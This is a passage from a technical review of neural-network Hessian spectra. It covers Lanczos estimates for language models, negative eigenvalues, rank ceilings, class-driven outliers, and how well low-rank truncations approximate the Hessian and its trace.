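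A more basic limit is that the h_k are not eigenvalues of H. In the two-parameter example from the first section, the curvatures along (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both 3, while the eigenvalues are 4 and 2. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million independent directions, and the gradient's singular directions cover at most a thousand of them. Calvo concludes that curvature concentrates on effectively one direction per layer, but this holds only among the directions measured. The method would miss large curvature along u₁v₂ᵀ, for example.

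The split is still useful for comparing architectures. The mean α was close to 2 in convolutional layers, but 1.30 in the attention layers and 1.00 in the other hidden layers of a small GPT-2 model, so for the same γ, curvature falls more slowly along the gradient's directions in the transformer. The transformer figures are less settled than the others because the largest transformer tested had 85 million parameters, and the paper lists α for a GPT-2 output layer as 4.53 in one table and 2.02 in another. The training task may explain some of the variation, since switching GPT-2 from language modelling to a two-class problem raised α from 0.73 to 1.59 in one type of layer.

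### A language model's spectrum in detail

The most detailed spectrum of a language model so far comes from Meterez and colleagues. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 150 million parameters (168 million including the matrices that convert between tokens and internal vectors) on 3 billion tokens of web text. They measured the model's Hessian and its Gauss-Newton matrix G at three points in training, for batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024. Their 1,200 Lanczos steps covered eigenvalues spanning about six orders of magnitude.

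At batch sizes 1 and 64, the spectrum split into a head and a tail, each falling roughly as a power law. The split came at a rank close to the model's vocabulary size of 8,192 tokens. It disappeared at a batch size of 1,024, where they argue that Adam can rescale away the head's large eigenvalues.

A split of this kind suggests a large value for k. Storing 8,192 eigenvectors of a model with 168 million parameters takes about 1.4 trillion numbers, or 5.5 terabytes at four bytes each. A smaller k would put the cutoff inside the head, where the eigenvalues also fall gradually. The usual finding of a handful of outlier eigenvalues comes from classifiers with ten or a hundred classes, while a language model chooses among thousands of tokens.

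Meterez and colleagues fitted tail exponents of about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for H. At these rates, the rank has to grow about 11-fold for G's eigenvalues to fall tenfold, and about 35-fold for H's. Anyone who measures G and assumes that H falls equally fast will therefore underestimate how much curvature lies far down the spectrum. The exponent for H is also less certain, because its error bands were wider.

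The tail had nearly the same shape for every batch size, with or without Adam's rescaling, and the match was closest for G between ranks 100,000 and 10 million. The spectra also changed little between the middle and the end of training. This suggests that the tail is a stable feature of the model and not noise in one checkpoint, but the measurements cover only one architecture, one model size and one optimizer.

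These exponents are far below the 1.6 to 3.9 that Calvo reports for individual layers. The two sets of exponents are compatible but not interchangeable, because Calvo fitted a few dozen strong gradient directions within single layers, while Meterez and colleagues fitted the far tail of the whole matrix's spectrum.

Meterez and colleagues estimated a tail of millions of eigenvalues from only 1,200 Ritz values, so each Ritz value in the tail represents a large block of eigenvalues. For any chosen value λ, Gauss-Radau quadrature gives lower and upper limits on the estimated number of eigenvalues above λ, and these limits form the error bands. The bands were tight enough to determine the overall slope, and the method recovered the tails of artificial spectra with known eigenvalues. It could still miss a narrow gap inside one of the blocks. The measurement therefore supports a power law as the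 broad shape of the tail, but does not show that the eigenvalues follow it smoothly at every rank.

### What a few Lanczos steps can distinguish

For larger models, researchers have used far fewer steps. A short run can make a power law look like a gap. For example, if a matrix has a million eigenvalues equal to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and Lanczos iteration starts from a vector with equal components along all the eigenvectors, the Ritz values after two steps are about 0.73 and 0.000012. By their weights, the first represents about three eigenvalues and the second all the rest. A plot would show one clear outlier and a bulk at zero, with a factor of 60,000 between them, even though neighbouring eigenvalues in the true spectrum differ by at most a factor of 2.

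More steps fill in the space between the two values from the top down. Each new Ritz value near the upper edge at first looks like an isolated outlier, whether or not there is a gap beneath it. An outlier in a short run is therefore good evidence that large eigenvalues exist, but poor evidence of a gap just below them. Repeating the run with twice as many steps is a simple way to test for a gap, because a real one stays empty.

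This matters for Granziol and Juarev's results. The outliers they saw in Pythia-160M at well-chosen step sizes remained when they used 30 times as much text. The spectrum of the larger Pythia-1.4B was fairly consistent over the same range of step sizes. From this they conclude that global curvature becomes more stable as models grow, although two models are weak evidence of a trend. For accuracy, they kept every Lanczos vector and made each new one perpendicular to all the previous ones.

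Granziol and Juarev could not be as careful with their largest model, OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They ran ten Lanczos iterations on Wikipedia text cut into 64-token sequences, and did not correct the vectors for lost orthogonality. They describe their plot as the first estimate of a spectral density for a language model of that size, but call it only indicative. An earlier system, *HessFormer* (2025), had reached 70 billion parameters.

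The rule of thumb from the previous section puts the limit of a ten-step run at about a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue. When a spectrum has large eigenvalues of both signs, the iteration splits its steps between the two ends, so the limit is closer to a twenty-fifth. A run this short can find extreme eigenvalues, but it can't distinguish a gap from a power law or provide a decay exponent. For models with more than a billion parameters, the first premise therefore rests on extrapolation from smaller models.

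### Negative eigenvalues and the meaning of "top"

The estimated spectrum of the 120-billion-parameter model includes extremely large negative eigenvalues. If the Hessian-vector products are accurate, the Hessian must have negative eigenvalues this large, because in exact arithmetic no Ritz value can lie outside the range of the true eigenvalues. This holds for any number of iterations.

That accuracy is open to doubt because the finite-difference step may have been too small. A unit vector with 120 billion entries has a typical entry of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so Granziol and Juarev's step of 10⁻⁴ moved a typical weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In their own test on Pythia-160M, the outliers vanished at a larger movement of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Rounding could therefore have distorted the products, unless the larger model's weights are much smaller or the Lanczos vectors are concentrated on few of them. Granziol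 and Juarev saw no obvious artefacts of low precision, but such artefacts would be hard to see in only ten Ritz values. In Calvo's much smaller networks, the negative curvature that finite differences produced was spurious in half of the cases, so Calvo discarded the method. Repeating the run with several step sizes would help show whether rounding affected the result.

Large negative eigenvalues would not be surprising here. The Hessian of a loss cannot have a negative eigenvalue at a minimum, because a small step along the corresponding eigenvector would lower the loss. But a released language model is not at a minimum of its loss on 64-token pieces of Wikipedia. Its developers trained it on other data and for other purposes, and have not published the details. Granziol and Juarev interpret the negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model has not memorized the text, and suggest a possible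 link to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make false statements. The eigenvalues alone support only the weaker conclusion that the model is not at a minimum of the loss that Granziol and Juarev measured.

Small networks close to a minimum of their own training loss have quite different spectra. In the digit-recognition networks of Sagun and colleagues, the most negative eigenvalues were smaller than 10⁻⁴ in magnitude, while the largest positive ones reached several hundredths. Keeping only the top of such a spectrum would exclude all the negative eigenvalues.

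The scale of the parameters can also create large negative eigenvalues, as in the rescaled Hessian that Meterez and colleagues computed to match Adam. They traced its extreme negative eigenvalues almost entirely to one type of weight matrix, the one that feeds the hidden neurons in each layer's feed-forward block. They suspect the cause is neurons that are almost never active, because Adam divides by a gradient estimate that shrinks toward zero for such neurons. In their set-up, the divisor could fall as low as 10⁻⁸, which would turn a curvature of −10⁻⁶ into −100. Rescaling can therefore turn a negligible curvature into one of the largest eigenvalues in magnitude.

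Researchers often have practical reasons to measure a loss that the network has not minimized. Fernandez and colleagues computed the top eigenspace of a ResNet-18 from 5,000 ImageNet test images after 8,000 training steps, when the network had not yet completed one pass through the training data and classified only 17% of test images correctly. They used test images because random changes to the training images made the training Hessian vary from one evaluation to the next. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, where they could use both, test and training data gave almost the same overlap between top eigenvectors and large weights, the property they were studying. This supports using test data to measure the overlap, but it does not show that the eigenvalues have the same signs on test and training data.

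When a Hessian has large negative eigenvalues, its "top" eigenvalue can mean the largest by absolute value or the largest by signed value. At the point (0, 1), the Hessian of the Rosenbrock function from the previous section has eigenvalues −38 and 20. A rank-1 truncation holds 78% of the squared Frobenius norm if it keeps −38, the largest by absolute value, but only 22% if it keeps 20, the largest by signed value. The second premise relies on ranking by absolute value, which Fernandez and colleagues also use.

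The largest stable learning rate, however, depends on the signed eigenvalue, through the factor 1 − ηλ from the first section. For λ = 20, gradient descent is stable only if η is below 0.1. For λ = −38, the factor is above 1 at every learning rate, so the parameters move away from the stationary point and the loss falls. The eigenvalue 20 therefore sets the limit on the learning rate, even though −38 is almost twice as large in absolute value.

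## Predicting how many eigenvalues are large

The number of training examples, the number of outputs and the widths of the layers limit how many eigenvalues can differ from zero. The number of outliers is usually much smaller than this limit, and in classifiers it depends mostly on the number of classes. One can estimate both the limit and the number of outliers before running Lanczos iteration.

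### Ceilings from rank

The Gauss-Newton matrix G is an average of N terms JₙᵀCₙJₙ, one for each training example. With K outputs, Cₙ is a K × K matrix, so each term has rank at most K. The ranks of the terms add up at most, which gives

rank(G) ≤ N × K

With cross-entropy, adding the same number to all K outputs leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so each Cₙ has rank at most K − 1 and the bound becomes N(K − 1).

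The largest digit-recognition network that Sagun and colleagues measured had 55,660 parameters and was trained on 1,000 images from 10 classes. With cross-entropy, its G has at most 9,000 nonzero eigenvalues and therefore at least 46,660 zero eigenvalues. Their smallest network had only 7,960 parameters, so the bound exceeds the total number of eigenvalues and doesn't guarantee that any are zero. The bound is even less useful for a language model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and 3 billion tokens of training text, where it is about 25 trillion.

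A shortage of examples can't be the main reason so many eigenvalues are near zero either. Arjevani points out that this bulk persists when examples far outnumber parameters, and even in the Hessian of the expected loss, which corresponds to unlimited data.

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, consider such bounds too coarse to be useful. They derive exact ranks for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinearity in between. Let r be the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary, and let q be the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. If every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows, then for squared loss

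rank(G) = q(r + K − q)

They prove this formula. For the full Hessian they prove only an upper bound, but the ranks they computed matched

rank(H) = 2qM − Dq² + q(r + K)

where M is the total number of hidden units and D is the number of weight matrices.

A linear network with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, and 10 outputs has 2,720 weights. If the inputs vary in all 64 directions, q is 10, so G has rank 640 and H has rank 1,000 − 300 + 740 = 1,440. However many layers the network has, it computes a single 10 × 64 matrix, and the loss depends only on that matrix's 640 entries, which is why G has rank 640. Making the hidden layers ten times wider raises the number of weights to 81,200 and the rank of H to 10,440, but leaves the rank of G at 640. The share of exactly flat directions in H rises from 47% to 87%. As the network fits its data, R shrinks and the rank of H falls toward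 that of G.

Networks with ReLU or tanh units have many tiny eigenvalues where linear networks have exact zeros. Singh and colleagues computed the full Hessian of a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, then reconstructed it using only as many eigenvectors as the linear formula gives. The relative error was 0.002%. The formula therefore predicts well where the negligible eigenvalues begin in small networks, but the k it gives can be too large to be practical, since in the example above it would keep more than half of the eigenvectors.

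### Class means and outliers

Rank does not determine the number of outliers, since a matrix of rank 640 may have ten or none. To explain the outliers, Papyan split G into a part from the average gradients of the classes and a part from the spread around those averages, as Arjevani describes.

For cross-entropy, G is also the Fisher matrix, the average of ggᵀ with labels drawn from the model's predictions. When the drawn label is the correct one, a well-trained classifier's gradient is close to zero, so nearly all of G comes from wrong labels. Group these gradients by the true class of the example. Let π_c be the share of all draws that fall in group c, and let m_c be the group's mean gradient. Then

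G ≈ Σ π_c m_c m_cᵀ + (spread within the groups)

The sum has one term per class, so its rank is at most K.

Whether these K directions stand out depends on how the remaining variation is spread across dimensions. Suppose the draws split into ten equal groups whose mean gradients are perpendicular and have length 1. Individual gradients deviate from their group's mean by vectors of length 3, in random directions within a space of 10,000 dimensions. Each group mean then produces an eigenvalue of about 0.1, while the deviations produce 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.0009. The outliers are about 110 times larger than the bulk, although the means supply only a tenth of the gradients' average squared length. If the same deviations filled only 90 dimensions, their eigenvalues would also be 0.1 and the gap would disappear.

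Gur-Ari and colleagues tested whether the number of large eigenvalues depends on the labels or on the natural clusters in the data. They relabelled the MNIST images of handwritten digits as odd or even, which leaves ten kinds of digit but only two classes, and found two large eigenvalues. When they assigned the ten original labels to images at random, there were still ten large eigenvalues. Both results suggest that the labels determine the number.

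They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes. The density of its eigenvalues, averaged over 200 runs, dipped near the 100th largest. The dip is weaker evidence than a gap would be, and they say its exact position is hard to determine.

The rule has exceptions. The tanh networks in the previous section mostly had 2 to 4 large eigenvalues when trained on 10 or 20 clusters. Random labels are a disputed case. In *Dissecting Hessian*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a gap in the spectrum of a single layer's Hessian after training on true labels, but not after training on random ones. Gur-Ari's group measured the whole Hessian, so both results may be correct.

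### Two clusters and a softmax

Gur-Ari and colleagues also give a model small enough to solve by hand. The data form two clusters in d dimensions, each shrunk to a single point. The points are perpendicular unit vectors μ₁ and μ₂. The network has no hidden layer, only a weight vector for each class, θ₁ and θ₂. A softmax function turns the scores θ₁·x and θ₂·x into probabilities. The loss is

L = ½ log(1 + e^(−a)) + ½ log(1 + e^(−b))

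where a = (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and b = (θ₂ − θ₁)·μ₂ are the margins by which the correct class leads on each cluster.

The 2d weights affect the loss only through a and b, so 2d − 2 directions are exactly flat, and the gradient lies in the other two. Let p be the probability of the wrong class on the first cluster. The second derivative of log(1 + e^(−a)) with respect to a is p(1 − p). The gradient of a with respect to the weights is (μ₁, −μ₁), whose squared length of 2 cancels the ½ in the loss. One eigenvalue is therefore p(1 − p), and the second cluster gives the other in the same way. If p is ½ on both clusters, both eigenvalues are 0.25, and if p is 0.01, both are 0.0099. Late in training, p shrinks in proportion to 1/(ηt), where t is the number of steps. The top eigenvalues then shrink at the same rate, but there are still two of them.

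With K clusters and K classes, the data consist of K distinct points, so the rank bound allows at most K(K − 1) nonzero eigenvalues, or 90 for ten classes. If the model gives every class the same probability, all 90 are equal and there are no outliers. If training has reduced the probability of each wrong class to a small number ε, ten eigenvalues are about ε and 80 are ε/10. The ten large ones belong to directions that raise the correct class's score against all the others, while the 80 small ones belong to directions that only shift scores among the wrong classes. In this model, the number of outliers matches the number of classes as a result of training.

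In simulations with 1,000 dimensions, Gur-Ari and colleagues gave the clusters a small spread, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The large eigenvalues remained, and small nonzero eigenvalues appeared in the bulk. Adding a bias for each class made one of the K large eigenvalues smaller than the rest, which may help explain why some studies count K outliers and others K − 1.

### The mean input of a layer

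The top eigenvectors of a single layer have a simple form. Wu and colleagues derive it from an approximation like K-FAC's, where a is the layer's input and B holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs:

layer Hessian ≈ (average of aaᵀ) ⊗ (average of B)

Each eigenvector of the right-hand side combines an eigenvector of the first factor with one of the second.

In most layers one direction dominates the first factor. ReLU units never output negative numbers, so the inputs a to the next layer have a large mean ā. The average of aaᵀ is āāᵀ plus the covariance of the inputs. Suppose a layer has 100 independent inputs with mean 0.4 and variance 0.34, roughly what ReLU units produce from standard normal values. Then āāᵀ has an eigenvalue of 100 × 0.4² = 16, while the eigenvalues of the covariance are all 0.34. Inputs in real networks are correlated, which makes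 the gap smaller. In the networks that Wu's group measured, the largest eigenvalue of āāᵀ was on average 12 times that of the covariance, and the ratio ranged from 2.3 to 30. The leading eigenvector of the average of aaᵀ was almost parallel to ā, with an average squared cosine of 0.997.

A top eigenvector of the layer, reshaped into a weight matrix, is therefore close to a multiple of uāᵀ, where u is a direction in the layer's output. Changing the weights along this eigenvector moves the output along u by a similar amount on most examples, much as changing the layer's bias would.

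The average of B determines how many of these eigenvectors have large eigenvalues. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a wide two-layer network with random weights and Gaussian inputs, the average of B at the first layer has rank approximately K − 1. This has been observed in trained networks but not proved.

Batch normalization, which shifts each unit's values to a mean of zero, removes most of ā. In networks that use it, Wu's group found weaker outliers and eigenvectors further from the form uāᵀ. The pattern was also weaker in the early layers of deeper networks. A user can check whether a layer is likely to follow this pattern by comparing the squared length of ā with the average squared length of a, which requires only forward passes.

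### Depth as a cause of outliers

The nonzero eigenvalues can form two clusters even when the inputs have equal variance in every direction. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, study this case in deep linear networks that learn a map using s input directions and s output directions, all with the same strength. After training with a suitable initialization, s² eigenvalues are D times larger than the other nonzero ones, where D is again the number of weight matrices.

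The factor D comes from counting the layers that can make a given change to the overall map. If the change connects an input direction and an output direction that the network already uses, all D layers can make it, and their contributions to the curvature add up. If only the input direction is new, only the first layer can make the change, because later layers receive no signal from that direction. If only the output direction is new, only the last layer can. If both are new, no single layer can, and the eigenvalue is zero.

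The worked example has 10 inputs, 16 outputs, three weight matrices and s = 4. The theory predicts 16 large eigenvalues, each three times the size of the 72 smaller ones, and a simulation matched this prediction. With tanh units added, the ratio between the two sizes also followed the number of layers, from 2 to 7.

The class account does not predict this dependence on depth or a count of s². But a ratio equal to the number of layers is modest. The single-unit model of Sagun and colleagues has no depth, yet its outlier was about 900 times larger than the top of the bulk. Depth can widen a gap, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of gaps that large.

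### Approximate symmetry as a cause of the bulk

Weight changes that leave the output unchanged may be a separate cause of the near-zero eigenvalues. In a two-layer linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ does not change the output for any invertible matrix M. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, M has 400 entries, so 400 of the 460 weight directions are flat and 60 are not.

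Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, argue that most of these flat directions remain approximately flat in nonlinear networks. They gradually turned the linear units of this small network into ReLU units and computed the Hessian at the minimum. The eigenvalues that had been zero grew in proportion to the square of the nonlinearity's strength. With full ReLU units, the Hessian had 63 large eigenvalues, the 60 from the linear count and 3 more from the average gradient of the outputs. The eigenvectors of the small eigenvalues still lay almost entirely in the linear network's flat space.

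They then tested a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The network had 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and 410,880 weights. For its linear counterpart, the formula for the rank of G predicted 900 directions of high curvature, from r = 100 strong input directions times K − 1 = 9 effective outputs in place of K. Apart from nine outliers, the ReLU network's first 900 eigenvectors were nearly perpendicular to the predicted flat space, and its first 5,000 covered 95% of the predicted high-curvature space.

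The edge at 900 is sharp partly because the 100 strongest input directions had been rescaled to equal variance, while the others were left much weaker. With the original variances, the transition was gradual. The experiment is good evidence about which directions are flat, but it does not show that there is a natural cutoff on ordinary data.

The arguments in this section lead to very different numbers of large eigenvalues for this one network, assuming it trains on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The depth estimate uses s = 9 and extends a theory of linear networks.

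| Basis | What it estimates | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Examples × effective outputs | Ceiling on nonzero eigenvalues of G | 450,000 (no restriction) |
| Linear rank, all inputs | Non-negligible eigenvalues of G | 27,648 |
| Linear rank, 100 strong input directions | Non-negligible eigenvalues of G | 900 |
| Depth | Eigenvalues up to 3 times larger than the rest | 81 |
| Class means | Outliers | 9 or 10 |

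Only the last number is a sensible first guess for a small k. The class account does not predict how much curvature lies between the 10th eigenvalue and the 900th.

Arjevani also uses symmetry to explain the outliers. The method compares a trained network with a nearby reference case in which all classes are identical and one eigenvalue occurs K − 1 times. On the real data, this eigenvalue splits into K − 1 separate outliers, so 15 clusters give 14 outliers. The approach also covers regression, where there are no classes. For a single-output network that learns a sum of ReLU functions of d inputs, the number of outliers grows in proportion to d, whereas a count based on outputs would predict one.

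### Vocabularies as classes

In a language model, each token in the vocabulary is a class, so the class account predicts about as many outlier eigenvalues as there are tokens in the vocabulary. This fits the break in the spectrum that Meterez and colleagues found near rank 8,192, the vocabulary size of their model. The class account does not explain why the eigenvalues before the break fall gradually.

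Unequal token frequencies may be one reason. G weights each class mean by its share π_c. If the i-th most common token has a share proportional to 1/i, and the mean gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the eigenvalues also fall as 1/i. The largest would be 8,192 times the smallest, with no gap between them, and the eigenvalues for the rarest tokens could be indistinguishable from the bulk.

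The softmax example also assumed equal probabilities for all wrong classes, but a language model often divides most of its probability among a few plausible next tokens. If two tokens each have a probability of ½, the loss curves strongly along the direction that raises one token's score and lowers the other's. Many such pairs could produce more large eigenvalues than there are tokens.

Under the symmetry account, the near-zero eigenvalues start much further down the spectrum. By the linear formula, 100 strong input directions and 8,192 tokens would give 819,100 non-negligible eigenvalues. Kühn and Rosenow expect their mechanism to apply to the fully connected blocks of transformers, but they tested only small fully connected and convolutional networks. The depth result is also hard to apply to transformers, because Deng and colleagues analyse a plain chain of layers, while transformers have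 skip connections that let signals bypass layers.

These accounts make the vocabulary size a reasonable place to look for a break in a language model's spectrum, but none of them predicts the tail exponents that Meterez and colleagues fitted. Finding how much curvature lies beyond the break requires measuring the spectrum.

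## Choosing the rank and bounding the error

The error of a rank-k truncation depends only on the eigenvalues it leaves out, so anyone who knows the spectrum can compute the error for every k in advance. Choosing which error to limit is harder, because the same truncation can have almost no error by one measure and a large error by another.

### The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem

Number the eigenvalues of H by absolute value, so that |λ₁| ≥ |λ₂| ≥ … ≥ |λ_p|. Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, trace the theorem to a 1936 paper by Eckart and Young, who showed that no matrix of rank k or less is closer to H in Frobenius norm than H_k. The remaining distance is

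‖H − H_k‖_F = √(λ²_{k+1} + … + λ²_p)

For symmetric matrices the proof is short. Let B be any matrix of rank k or less, and let P be the projection onto the space that the columns of B span, which has at most k dimensions. Deleting the part of H − B inside that space cannot increase its norm. B lies wholly inside the space, so what remains is H − PH, and in Frobenius norm

‖H − B‖² ≥ ‖H − PH‖² = ‖H‖² − ‖PH‖²

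Written out in the eigenvectors of H,

‖PH‖² = w₁λ₁² + … + w_pλ_p², with w_i = ‖Pu_i‖²

Each weight w_i lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to the dimension of the space, which is at most k. The weighted sum of the squared eigenvalues is therefore largest when the k largest have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. So ‖H − B‖² is at least the sum of the remaining squared eigenvalues, and H_k attains this bound.

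H_k is also the best choice in spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. Its error is then |λ_{k+1}|, the largest magnitude among the discarded eigenvalues. No B of rank at most k can do better, because the span of u₁, …, u_{k+1} has k + 1 dimensions and so contains a vector v of length one with Bv = 0. Then (H − B)v = Hv, and the length of Hv is at least |λ_{k+1}|. According to Duan and Montúfar, Mirsky extended the result in 1960 to every norm that depends only on the singular values, which for a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

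### Absolute and signed order

Eigenvalues are ranked by absolute value because of the squares in the proof. *A representation-learning game for classes of prediction tasks* (2024) states the theorem for all symmetric matrices, but the same appendix defines λ₁ as the largest signed eigenvalue. The theorem then fails for the Rosenbrock Hessian with eigenvalues −38 and 20, because signed ordering keeps 20 and drops −38. Sorting by signed value gives the optimum only if no negative eigenvalue is larger in magnitude than the smallest eigenvalue kept. This always holds for G with the usual losses.

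The code by Nilsen and colleagues sorts eigenvalues by signed value. If the k eigenvalues it keeps are all positive, the result is the closest matrix to H among those with rank at most k and no negative eigenvalues. This may suit a user whose later steps require positive curvature, but the distance to H then includes every negative eigenvalue, however large.

*Spectral Perturbation Bounds for Low-Rank Approximation with Applications to Privacy* (2025) points out that large negative eigenvalues can also make H_k unstable. If the two largest eigenvalues in magnitude are 5 and −4.9, they are 9.9 apart, but their absolute values differ by only 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from both gives 4.9 and −5, which switches the rank-1 truncation to a perpendicular direction. The relevant gap is therefore the one between absolute values.

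### An optimal truncation that misses most of the trace

Suppose a Hessian H has eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to one millionth, and a user keeps the first 100. The squared eigenvalues sum to 1.645, and the first 100 contribute 1.635, so H₁₀₀ retains 99.4% of the squared Frobenius norm. The error is 0.0997 in Frobenius norm, about 8% of the norm of H, and 1/101 in spectral norm.

The trace of H, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is 14.39, but the first 100 eigenvalues contribute only 5.19, or 36%. A random direction has the same expected squared component, one millionth, along every eigenvector, so the average curvature along it is the trace divided by a million, and H₁₀₀ accounts for 36% of that average. Mirsky's extension also covers the norm that sums the absolute eigenvalues of the error. No other matrix of rank 100 comes closer to H in that norm, so the smallest possible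 error is 64%.

Squaring causes the difference. The 100th eigenvalue is a hundredth of the first, but its square is a ten-thousandth. The 999,900 discarded eigenvalues are individually tiny, and squaring makes even their total negligible. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the two measures can diverge:

|λ_{k+1}| + … + |λ_p| ≤ √(p − k) × ‖H − H_k‖_F

In the example, the right-hand side is about 100, seven times the full trace. A small Frobenius error bounds the sum of the discarded eigenvalues less tightly as their number grows.

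The gap between the leading eigenvalues' shares of the squared norm and of the trace widens as the number of parameters grows. If the 1/i pattern continued to a billion eigenvalues, the first 100 would still hold 99.4% of the squared norm, but their share of the trace would fall to 24%. The sum of squares barely grows because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of convergence to bound the variance of an estimate of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Under power-law decay, the bound does not depend on the number of parameters.

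When the eigenvalues decay more slowly, the top eigenvectors hold a smaller share of both the squared norm and the trace. Meterez and colleagues found that eigenvalues in the tail of a language model's Hessian were roughly proportional to i^(−0.65). If the whole spectrum decayed at that rate, the top 100 of a million eigenvectors would hold 80% of the squared norm and about 3% of the trace.

### Measured reconstruction errors

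Using 200 shrunken images of handwritten digits, Singh and colleagues plotted how the relative error for a small ReLU network falls from 100% as the truncation keeps more eigenvectors. They plotted separate curves for H, G and the remainder R, and the 0.002% error they measured is one point on one of these curves.

At the rank given by their linear formula, they obtained similar results with tanh units and with ELU, a smoothed variant of ReLU, for both squared loss and cross-entropy. Results were also similar for networks with three hidden layers of 50, 40 and 30 units.

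If 0.002% is a relative Frobenius error, the retained eigenvalues must also account for nearly all of the trace. With 10 outputs and 64 inputs that vary in every direction, the formula discards 1,280 eigenvalues, and the square root of 1,280 is about 36. By the inequality above, the discarded eigenvalues then add up to at most 0.07% of the Frobenius norm, which is no larger than the sum of all the absolute eigenvalues.

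However, the curves are weak evidence for a small k, because the formula keeps up to 2,590 of 5,950 eigenvectors even for the larger networks (49 inputs, 10 outputs, squared loss).

### The error for a given move

Suppose a user wants to predict how the loss changes under a move δ. Replacing H with H_k leaves the gradient term of the Taylor expansion unchanged and removes from the second-order term

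½ [λ_{k+1}(u_{k+1}ᵀδ)² + … + λ_p(u_pᵀδ)²]

The largest discarded eigenvalue has magnitude |λ_{k+1}|, which is the spectral norm of the discarded part of the Hessian. The error in the quadratic model is therefore at most ½|λ_{k+1}|‖δ_bulk‖², where δ_bulk is the part of δ outside the top eigenspace. This bound doesn't include the error from the loss's higher-order terms.

For a move of length one in the 1/i example, the bound is 1/202, or about 0.005. The table compares several such moves from a point where the gradient is zero.

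| Move of length one | True rise | Rise predicted by H₁₀₀ | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal components along the top 100 eigenvectors | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0% |
| 1% of squared length in the top 100, 99% in the bulk, evenly within each | 0.000264 | 0.000259 | 1.7% |
| Equal components along all eigenvectors | 0.0000072 | 0.0000026 | 64% |
| Along the 101st eigenvector | 0.005 | 0 | 100% |

The prediction has no error for a move within the top eigenspace. The second row shows that the prediction can be good even when a move lies mostly outside that space. A random direction has about 0.01% of its squared length in the top eigenspace, and at 0.018% the top eigenspace and the bulk already contribute equally to the rise in loss. In the last row, which is the worst case, the error equals the bound.

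For moves with equal components along all eigenvectors, the bound holds but is uninformative, because it is about a thousand times larger than the actual error. Rounding the weights to save memory can produce a long move of this kind. If each of the million weights changes by 0.01, up or down at random, the squared length of the move is 100. The loss rises by 0.00072 on average, and H₁₀₀ predicts a rise of 0.00026. The error is therefore 0.00046, while the bound is 0.5.

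Turning a matrix error into an error in the final quantity always requires some limit on the vectors that the matrix multiplies. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) bounds the change in expected loss when weight matrices are truncated. If the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the output and no input is longer than R, the expected loss changes by at most LR times the Frobenius error of the truncation. Replacing the Frobenius error with the spectral error would make this bound tighter, by a factor of ten for the 1/i spectrum.

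### Replacing the bulk with an average

Most of the missing trace is easy to restore without storing more eigenvectors. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the sum of the top k eigenvalues from an estimate of the trace and divides the remainder equally among the other p − k directions. In the 1/i example, this replaces each discarded eigenvalue with 0.0000092.

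The corrected matrix has the right trace and therefore the right average curvature along random directions, whereas H₁₀₀ alone missed 64% of it. The Frobenius error falls only from 0.0997 to 0.0993, so a user comparing the two approximations by that norm would see almost no reason to prefer the corrected one. Along the 101st eigenvector, however, the corrected matrix still predicts less than a thousandth of the true rise in loss.

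The average is a much safer choice for the missing eigenvalues than the smallest eigenvalue kept, which Nilsen and colleagues mention as one possible value. Using the smallest one here would assign a curvature of 0.01 to 999,900 directions. The trace would be about 10,000 instead of 14, and the Frobenius error would be nearly eight times the norm of H. Setting the missing eigenvalues to zero would be far more accurate.

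The correction requires an estimate of the trace, which Hessian-vector products can supply. If the entries of a vector z are +1 or −1 at random, the expected value of zᵀHz is the trace of H, since the products of different entries average to zero. Hutchinson's method averages zᵀHz over many such vectors. *Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2020) first builds a low-rank approximation, computes its trace exactly and uses random vectors only for the remainder. For matrices without negative eigenvalues, the number of matrix-vector products it needs for a relative error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for Hutchinson's method.

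The Frobenius norm is the right measure for this purpose because, according to *Make the most of what you have* (2025), the mean squared error of Hutch++ is proportional to the squared Frobenius error of the best low-rank approximation. In the 1/i example, a user who already has the top 100 eigenvectors can estimate the missing trace of 9.2 with 100 more products, with a typical error of about 0.014. Applying 100 random vectors to the whole matrix instead could give an error of up to 0.18.

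### Rules for choosing k

*Numerical Matrix Decomposition* (2021) distinguishes between fixing the rank and minimizing the error, and fixing a tolerance and finding the smallest rank that meets it. Limited memory often forces the user to fix the rank. When there is a choice, the rule for choosing the rank matters more than the percentage, as the 1/i spectrum shows.

| Rule | Smallest k in the 1/i example |
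|---|---|
| Cut at the largest ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues | 1 |
| Keep 90% of the squared norm | 6 |
| Keep 99% of the squared norm | 61 |
| Limit the error to 0.001 for every move of length one | 499 |
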